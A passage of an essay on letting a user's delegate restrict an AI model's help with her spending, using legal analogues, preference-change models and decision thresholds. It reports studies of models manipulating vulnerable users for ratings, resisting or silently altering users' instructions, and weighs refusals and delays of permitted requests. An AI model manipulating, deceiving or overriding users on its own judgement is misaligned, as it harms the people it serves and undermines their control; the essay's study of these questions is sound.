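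South and colleagues warn, however, that people who are asked for approval too often start granting it without reading the requests. If the assistant asked Tom about every pair of shoes, he would probably be doing this by June, and might do the same for the flat. They suggest letting fixed rules handle routine cases and asking a person only about unusual ones. The seven-day limit does this, because the assistant doesn't need to ask Tom until Nadia wants to spend more than £2,000.

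Terms about conversation depend on the model's behaviour, so fixed rules can't enforce them. South and colleagues consider ordinary-language instructions too imprecise to enforce a permission by themselves, and recommend using them as guidance on top of firmer controls. The record could store Nadia's conversational terms in her exact words and supply them to the model whenever they apply. The model would still have to interpret them, so the maker would need to retest them with each new version of the model.

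## When a delegate's instruction should outrank the user's request

Software can apply the terms of Tom's appointment exactly, but someone still has to decide which terms should override Nadia's present request. Her terms resemble four legal arrangements, which differ in how they treat a later objection.

| | Who speaks | What triggers it | Can she override it while she has capacity? | How it ends |
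|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted contact | The firm, to a contact who decides nothing | The firm's concern about her safety, health or money | The contact gives no instruction to override | She removes the contact, or he withdraws |
| Power of attorney | The attorney | Signing, registration or a later event such as loss of capacity | Yes | She revokes it with capacity, or the attorney resigns or loses capacity |
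| Advance directive | She does, through what she said or wrote earlier | Loss of capacity, in the circumstances she described | Yes | She withdraws it or acts inconsistently with it |
| Ulysses contract | She does, against her own later objection | The event she described | She can usually refuse the care but can't cancel the document at once | The event or the maximum period ends, or she withdraws it formally |

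The law therefore gives little support to a delegate who wants to overrule a competent user. But an assistant seldom knows whether the user has capacity, and it can do milder things than a hospital, such as waiting until morning. Its maker could adopt any of these rules:

1. The present request always prevails.
2. The advance instruction prevails.
3. The delegate prevails once the trigger is met.
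4. The delegate may add protection or delay but may not compel or expose.

### The case for and against each rule

The simplest rule is to always obey the present request. The best argument for it is that an assistant with a long memory may otherwise overrule people because of its own picture of them. In *When History Overrides Intent*, Yang (2026) had six models each talk with a simulated executive about removing a senior employee, Alex. After ten rounds, the executive asked for a message that went against the direction of the conversation, such as an email offering Alex the job back. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the message in 4 of 45 runs, Kimi K2.6 in 26 and GPT-5.5 in all 45. When five of the models received the requests without the conversation, they complied every time. Nadia would not want an assistant to resist her plans merely because they were new.

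The main objection is that this rule prevents her from arranging the protection she wants. Yang complains about interventions that the user never authorised, but one of the public reports in the study describes one that the user had authorised. A programmer who wanted to learn had told an assistant at the start of a project never to write complete code. When the programmer later asked for complete code, the assistant declined, and the programmer was delighted.

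A user's approval in the moment can also be a poor guide if the system has helped produce it. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models to win good ratings from simulated users. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else.

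If the advance instruction prevails, Nadia gets what she asked for in the spring. She wrote both messages, but only the earlier one with the other in mind. Her choice of a lock also shows that she expects to be tempted. According to *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026), people who know they will face temptation prefer to bind themselves, whereas people who discount the future because it is uncertain prefer to keep their options open.

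The philosopher Richard Pettigrew's *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (2021) raises the most serious difficulty for this rule. It discusses the theory of resolute choice, which tells people to adopt the plan they now think best and follow it to the letter. Under this theory, someone who planned her whole life at 20 could never act on a new preference. Pettigrew doubts that "the dead hand of the past" should have so tight a grip. Nadia's 72-hour clause binds her only briefly, but the objection would be hard to answer if it lasted a year.

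If the delegate decides once the trigger is met, Tom can respond to facts Nadia did not foresee. He can ring the seller, learn that the flat is in their childhood street and raise the limit. But the whole dispute is then about whether the trigger has been met, and no available trigger is both quick and accurate.

German gambling law gives relatives a similar power, although the gambler has not appointed them. Meyer (2025), in *Mandatory Third-Party Exclusion of Individuals with Gambling Problems in Germany*, explains that operators must exclude a person if information from their staff or a report from someone else gives them reason to believe she is at risk of addiction or betting more than she can afford. She can submit a statement in reply. If she later applies to end the exclusion, the authority must tell the relatives who requested it, and they can make a new request.

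A delegate's appointment could include the same right to reply as these exclusions, but it should not copy their indefinite duration, because Nadia's episodes end. Only 3.2% of the 303,876 exclusions in 2024 came from relatives or operators, and Meyer suspects that operators hold back because problem gamblers are profitable. An AI company that earned a commission on purchases would have a similar reason to delay acting on Tom's instructions.

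A delegate who can only add protection or delay needs less proof, because their mistakes usually do less harm. FINRA's proposed hold on suspicious payments, for example, would not require anyone to find that the customer lacked capacity. The Colorado General Assembly (2025) used similar reasoning when it let people add themselves to a list that bars dealers from selling them guns. About 85% of suicide attempts with a gun are fatal, but only around 10% of people who survive a serious attempt later die by suicide, so a delay can save a life. People can ask to leave the list, but they then have to wait 30 days, according to Citizen Portal's account of the sponsors' presentation.

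However, a delay can have the same effect as a ban. If the seller wants an answer by morning, a one-day wait means Nadia loses the flat. A delegate could also impose one short delay after another. The rule therefore needs a limit on the total delay and an exception for real deadlines.

The ban on exposure (disclosing anything the user has not agreed to share or no longer agrees to share) can also prevent a delegate from helping. A bill in the Texas Legislature would let people who waive their right to buy guns name someone to be notified if they revoke the waiver or try to buy a gun. When a life is at stake, many people would want the warning sent even if they had since withdrawn their consent.

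### Models of changing preferences

Researchers in AI have tried to state the problem mathematically. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, start with Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. Their model has five parts:

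- the possible states of the world, *s*
- the person's possible cognitive states, *θ*, which include her preferences, beliefs and emotions
- the actions open to the AI system, *a*
- a transition rule, *T*(*s*′, *θ*′ | *s*, *θ*, *a*), which gives the probability of each next state of the world and of the person
- a reward function for each cognitive state, *R*<sub>*θ*</sub>(*s*, *a*, *s*′), which measures how the person in that state rates what happened.

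A standard model has a single reward function, so the best policy is the one with the highest expected total reward. Here, Nadia rates the same purchase differently when well than when manic, and the assistant's actions can affect which state she is in when she rates it. Carroll and colleagues call the problem *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is best by every reward function she could come to have. They compare eight objectives that a designer might choose.

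| Objective | Whose rating counts | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment, added up | It rewards making her easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end | It permits any manipulation that she ends up approving |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | It locks in early views, or pursues them after she has come to hate the result |
| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have given over time without the AI | It gives up on helping her improve on that course, and can still reward influence |
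| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, if the AI leaves the course of her preferences unchanged | It often permits only doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, one step ahead | It favours clickbait and ignores later costs |
| Privileged reward | One cognitive state's, chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose it, and pursuing it can still change her |
| ParetoUD | Every cognitive state she could reach | A single objection can rule out everything except doing nothing |

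Bob, who does not want to see conspiracy theories, is the clearest example of how real-time reward fails. He rates the first one −100, but it turns him into a believer who rates each later one +100. After three, the total is positive, so a system that maximises the total will convert him. Initial reward avoids this if Bob starts as a sceptic, but it fails Derek, whose great ambition is to be a poet. The system pushes him to become one, and when he finds that he hates the life, it keeps encouraging him because his younger self would have approved.

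Three of the objectives roughly match possible rules for Nadia's assistant. Initial reward, measured from the spring, resembles following her advance instruction, and myopic reward resembles obeying her present request. A rule that always follows the judgement she has when she is well uses a privileged reward, but it doesn't specify who decides when she is well.

ParetoUD, Carroll and colleagues' own proposal, accepts a policy only if every reachable version of the person rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. Of those policies, it excludes any that could be improved for one version without making it worse for another. Helping with the £40,000 fails because Nadia would object when well, whereas refusing passes because it amounts to doing nothing. That seems to support her clause. But ParetoUD would also stop the assistant from helping her buy a flat on a calm afternoon if any reachable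 version of her would rate the purchase as worse than doing nothing.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, make the same complaint, that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction. They accept that AI systems will influence people and propose limits on how. One limit is on the accumulated conflict between a person's layers of preference, from passing wants to lasting values:

Σ *γ*<sup>*t*</sup>*D*(*θ*<sub>*t*</sub>, *s*<sub>*t*</sub>) ≤ *ε*

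Here *D* is the amount of conflict at time *t*, *γ* reduces the weight of later conflict, and *ε* is the most conflict the designer will tolerate. In this formula, *s* includes the person's beliefs as well as the state of the world. Another constraint limits how dissatisfied she is when she looks back from her final state. For Nadia, that depends on which moment the designer treats as final. If it is a month after she recovers, she will probably regret the purchase, but if it is the height of the episode, she may be delighted with it.

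A person's judgment in hindsight is also unreliable if someone has manipulated them. Pettigrew imagines a government that uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail to make him adopt a child. He comes to love the child and is glad of the government's methods, but they still seem incompatible with his autonomy. Kanwal and Tran make protection against manipulation a separate requirement, and this example shows why they need one. Their framework is a mathematical sketch, so a designer would still have to choose the measures and the limits. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends this line of work from a single user to populations.

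### Pettigrew's weighted selves

Every objective in the table except ParetoUD needs a decision about whose rating to use. Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, instead treats a person as a group of selves at different times and combines their values. Each self decides by a weighted average of how much the past, present and future selves value an outcome. For Nadia, the value of an outcome *o* might be:

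*U*(*o*) = *w*<sub>1</sub>*u*<sub>spring</sub>(*o*) + *w*<sub>2</sub>*u*<sub>tonight</sub>(*o*) + *w*<sub>3</sub>*u*<sub>recovered</sub>(*o*)

The weights add up to 1. Suppose that, compared with not buying, the purchase is worth −4 to Nadia in the spring, +10 tonight and −8 after she recovers. With equal weights, the average is about −0.7, so she should not buy. If tonight gets half the weight and the other two get a quarter each, the average is +2, so she should buy. When spring and recovery share the remaining weight equally, she should buy if tonight gets more than 37.5% of the weight.

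The method is most useful for finding compromises, which an assistant might miss if it only asked which of Nadia's selves to follow. Suppose the seller would hold the flat for a week for a refundable £500, and that this is worth 0 to Nadia in the spring, +4 tonight and +1 after recovery. This option averages about 1.7 with equal weights and 2.25 with half the weight on tonight, so it beats both buying and refusing under both weightings.

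Pettigrew acknowledges that his approach leaves open how much weight each self deserves. If Nadia sets the weights tonight, she can give nearly all the weight to her current self, and if Tom sets them, the result may be Tom's opinion. The method also assumes that all her selves rate options on the same scale. Mania makes things feel more important, and if the flat were worth +100 to her tonight, it would win easily even with equal weights.

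One answer is to give no weight to what she wants while manic, on the theory that those wishes do not come from her true self. Many, but not all, respondents to the Bipolar UK survey would probably agree.

### How sure the assistant has to be

Even if everyone agreed that Nadia's present request should prevail when she has capacity and Tom's instruction when she lacks it, the assistant would have to act without knowing which was true. Let *p* be the probability that she lacks capacity, *W* the wrong done by overriding her if she is competent, and *H* the harm that following Tom would prevent if she is not. Following Tom has an expected benefit of *pH* and an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*W*. The benefit is greater when:

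*p* > *W*/(*W* + *H*)

Delaying a purchase for a day might have *W* = 1 and *H* = 9, so the assistant should follow Tom if the probability is above 10%. Disclosing a secret might have *W* = 6 and *H* = 4, which raises the threshold to 60%. These values are illustrative, but they show why the same evidence can justify following one instruction and not another. The next table reuses the earlier assumptions about how often Nadia is manic and how reliably Tom and a friend would notice. For simplicity, it also assumes that she can't make either decision during an episode.

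| Evidence | Probability that she lacks capacity | Delay for a day? | Disclose the secret? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, on a random night | 8% | No | No |
| Tom reports an episode | 40% | Yes | No |
| Tom and a friend report one independently | 84% | Yes | Yes |

Nadia's consent in the spring could change the first row. If imposing the delay on her while she is competent is half as wrong because she asked for it, the threshold falls to about 5%. The delay is then justified on any night of the year, whereas the same delay for a stranger would need some sign of trouble.

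The most serious objection to this arithmetic is that it weighs autonomy against harm, when autonomy should constrain what the assistant may do. Robert Nozick argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that rights limit what others may do to a person and are not goods to trade against benefits. The formula has no such limit. With *W* = 6, a harm of 594 would lower the threshold to 1%, so the assistant would expose the secrets of someone who was almost certainly competent.

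The constraint forbids overriding a competent person, but the assistant doesn't know whether Nadia is competent tonight. A person who refused any risk of breaking the constraint could never restrain anyone. Criminal courts similarly must not punish the innocent but have to convict on less than certain evidence. They demand strong proof and do not relax that standard when the crime is terrible. An assistant could also require a minimum probability that the user is not competent before any serious intrusion. For example, it might never disclose a secret when that probability is below 60%, however large the possible harm.

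Giving this reply means accepting part of the objection, because a fixed minimum constrains the arithmetic. The reply also doesn't settle whether Nadia can waive the constraint in advance. Pettigrew points out that the answer depends on whose autonomy matters. If it is the autonomy of Nadia's self tonight, the lock takes away an option she wants, but if it is the autonomy of the whole person, she is directing her own life by setting the lock. A short delay to check her capacity is acceptable on either view, but a lock lasting months is acceptable only if the whole-person view is right.

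### Nadia's three requests

The four rules treat the three requests in Nadia's message differently, supposing that the trigger has occurred.

| Rule | Help with £40,000 | End Tom's power over spending | Stop the warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present request | Help now | At once | At once |
| Advance instruction | Refuse above the limit | After 72 hours | After 72 hours |
| Delegate after the trigger | Tom decides | When the trigger no longer applies | When the trigger no longer applies |
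| Protection or delay | Wait for Tom or for 72 hours | After 72 hours | At once |

Protection or delay works best here. If Nadia is manic, she keeps her savings for at least three days. If she is well, she loses some time, and Tom learns nothing further that she wants to keep from him. Tom may not hear about an episode he could have helped with, but he can still ring her, and a mistaken disclosure could not be undone.

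The seller's deadline makes delay more harmful. If losing the flat raises *W* from 1 to 4, the threshold for delaying rises from 10% to about 31%. The assistant should then try the refundable £500 first, which is within the limit, and offer to wake Tom. Asking Tom to raise the limit would reveal the purchase to him, so the assistant should ask only if she accepts the offer.

### Three harder cases

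Tom has the authority to limit Nadia's purchases, but he exceeds it when he tells the assistant not to help her apply for a job in Lisbon. He thinks the move would make her ill, and he may be right. On this matter, though, his message has no more authority than a friend's. The assistant can tell Nadia what he wrote and ask whether she has considered his concern, but it should help with the application.

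The case is harder if Nadia is about to take out a loan. Her terms cover only purchases, but a loan threatens the same savings and might well meet the threshold for a day's delay. Tom should still have no power to block it. If urgent need could widen a delegate's scope, a controlling partner like Martin would keep claiming urgent needs. The assistant can urge Nadia to wait until morning, and she can add loans to the terms once she is well.

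Tom could also abuse a power while staying within its terms, for example by cutting the spending limit to zero so that Nadia can't visit a boyfriend he dislikes. An attorney who did something similar would breach his duty of good faith. Software can't reliably detect a bad motive, but a minimum allowance that Tom can't reduce would prevent the worst abuses of this kind. Nadia can also read the log.

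**A user whose values have changed without illness.** Suppose Nadia has joined a religious community over the past year and wants to give it £40,000. She sleeps well and can explain what the gift would mean for her old age. Tom is appalled and thinks the old Nadia was wiser. Pettigrew observes that people tend to side with the earlier self when a change is brief and will reverse itself, as in temptation, but less so when it is lasting and comes from something profound, such as becoming a parent. Nadia's change is lasting, so Tom's view should carry no authority. Her 72-hour clause still applies to the gift because she wrote it without an exception, but three days is a short wait after a year of thought.

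It is hard to tell a real change in values from a passing one. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked more than 400 people which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney, and repeated some of the cases over several sessions. On average, people changed their answer to the same case 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the case was hard. Some seemed to have simplified their reasoning, while others varied without a clear pattern. A single reversal is therefore weak evidence of new values, even in someone who is well. Asking Nadia again a few days later would help, though an episode of mania could still be going on then.

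An assistant that has known Nadia for years might resist her new faith even without instructions from Tom. In Yang's experiment, Kimi K2.6 supplied the requested message in 8 of 15 runs when the executive had been consistent beforehand, but in only 4 of 15 when he had wavered. A person who is working out what she believes will usually waver. If Nadia's new faith conflicts with what the assistant remembers of her, it should at most ask her a question.

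**A delegate who asks the system to deceive the user.** Tom writes, "Tell her the bank's website is down." The assistant should not tell Nadia this lie, even though it would spare her an argument at 3 a.m. and might protect her savings better than an honest refusal, which could send her to another app. Nadia can contest a refusal, show that the trigger has not occurred or complain about Tom only if she knows that the assistant has refused her request.

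A deceived user is plainly in a poor position to object, and Yang's last experiment suggests how easily people miss this kind of interference. In a fictional scenario, 360 participants told an assistant to write a letter cancelling an investment. For 60 of them, it wrote a letter suspending the investment instead, without mentioning the change. Forty-five sent that letter, and 11 of them said afterwards that they still wanted to cancel. On average, the 60 thought the assistant had questioned their decision no more than participants whose assistant obeyed did. Yang could not tell who had noticed the change before sending, and many participants who got the letter they asked for also had second thoughts.

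Nadia might authorise the lie herself in the spring, as people agree to a placebo in a drug trial. That would answer the objection about consent, but whenever the assistant reported a fault, she would have to wonder whether Tom was behind it. She could get most of the benefit from an honest message in her own words, such as "You asked me in April to make you wait."

### Refusing help and acting against the user

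If the assistant refuses to make the payment, Nadia can still make it herself. If it emailed the seller to withdraw her offer, it would be acting against her. A refusal usually leaves her no worse off than if she had no assistant, which is also the comparison Carroll and colleagues use to define an AI system's influence. People normally have no right to someone else's help with a purchase, but withdrawing their offers behind their backs does violate their rights. Tom should therefore need much stronger grounds to have the assistant contact the seller than to have it wait.

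Refusing also affects what users do, though. In Yang's experiment, 88% of participants sent a letter when the assistant simply complied. Only 47% to 60% did when it openly challenged or resisted the cancellation, even though they could still get the letter they wanted by repeating their instruction. Even offering to give its view first reduced the figure to 61%. Every letter these participants sent did what they had asked, so open resistance stopped some of them from acting but did not lead anyone to send a letter that went against their instructions.

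The distinction also weakens as people come to depend on the assistant. For a blind user who does all her banking through it, a refusal may amount to a block, as it may for Claire if the assistant is the only way she can book a train without Martin noticing. The assistant should therefore refuse openly, give the reason and mention another way to do the task. For Nadia, that would mean telling her at 3 a.m. that her bank's app still works, which seems to defeat the purpose of refusing. In the spring, she could ask the assistant not to volunteer this, as long as it answers truthfully if she asks.

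### Whether switching makes the lock pointless

If Nadia can use another AI system, she can get around any restriction in the first. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) distinguishes hard commitments, which remove an option, from soft ones, which make it less attractive. Her clause looks like a hard commitment but is soft in practice, because it only adds the trouble of going elsewhere.

Gamblers who exclude themselves often find a way around the ban. *Self-exclusion from gambling* cites a study of people with lifetime bans from Missouri's casinos, in which only 13% had not gambled since enrolling, an average of about six years earlier. But people can benefit without stopping completely. *Qualitative Experience of Self-Exclusion Programs* cites a study in which 85% of those who excluded themselves stopped gambling or gambled less. Very short bans are also popular. According to Meyer,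 German online gamblers pressed a "panic button" 546,213 times in 2024, each time banning themselves for 24 hours. These figures do not show how much people would have gambled without the bans.

Switching raises the threshold only if people who are ill switch more often than people who are well. If half of each group goes elsewhere, a delay prevents half as much harm and does half as much wrong to competent users, so *H* and *W* fall in proportion and the threshold for a day's delay stays at 10%. If 80% of manic users and 50% of well users left, *H* would fall to 1.8 and *W* to 0.5, and the threshold would rise to about 22%.

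*Nationwide, Multioperator Self-Exclusion and Psychiatric Comorbidity in Patients with Gambling Disorder* gives some reason to expect this pattern. Among patients at a Swedish clinic, those who gambled despite excluding themselves more often had another psychiatric disorder. But a new chatbot would not know Nadia's accounts or have permission to pay from them, and setting it up would take time. The lock is probably most useful early in an episode, when a small obstacle might still make her stop and think.

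A shared register would close the gap. Colorado's list is meant to stop every licensed dealer in the state from selling guns to the people on it. Cooke reports in *Colorado's 'do not sell' firearms registry on pace to go live* that Colorado is the fifth state to pass such a law. AI companies could keep a similar list of users who want large purchases delayed. But it would identify people who have reason to distrust their own judgement, and fraudsters would want it. It would also let Martin lock Claire out of every assistant at once. Colorado checks identity to stop people from enrolling others, but that would not help Claire if Martin stood beside her while she enrolled.
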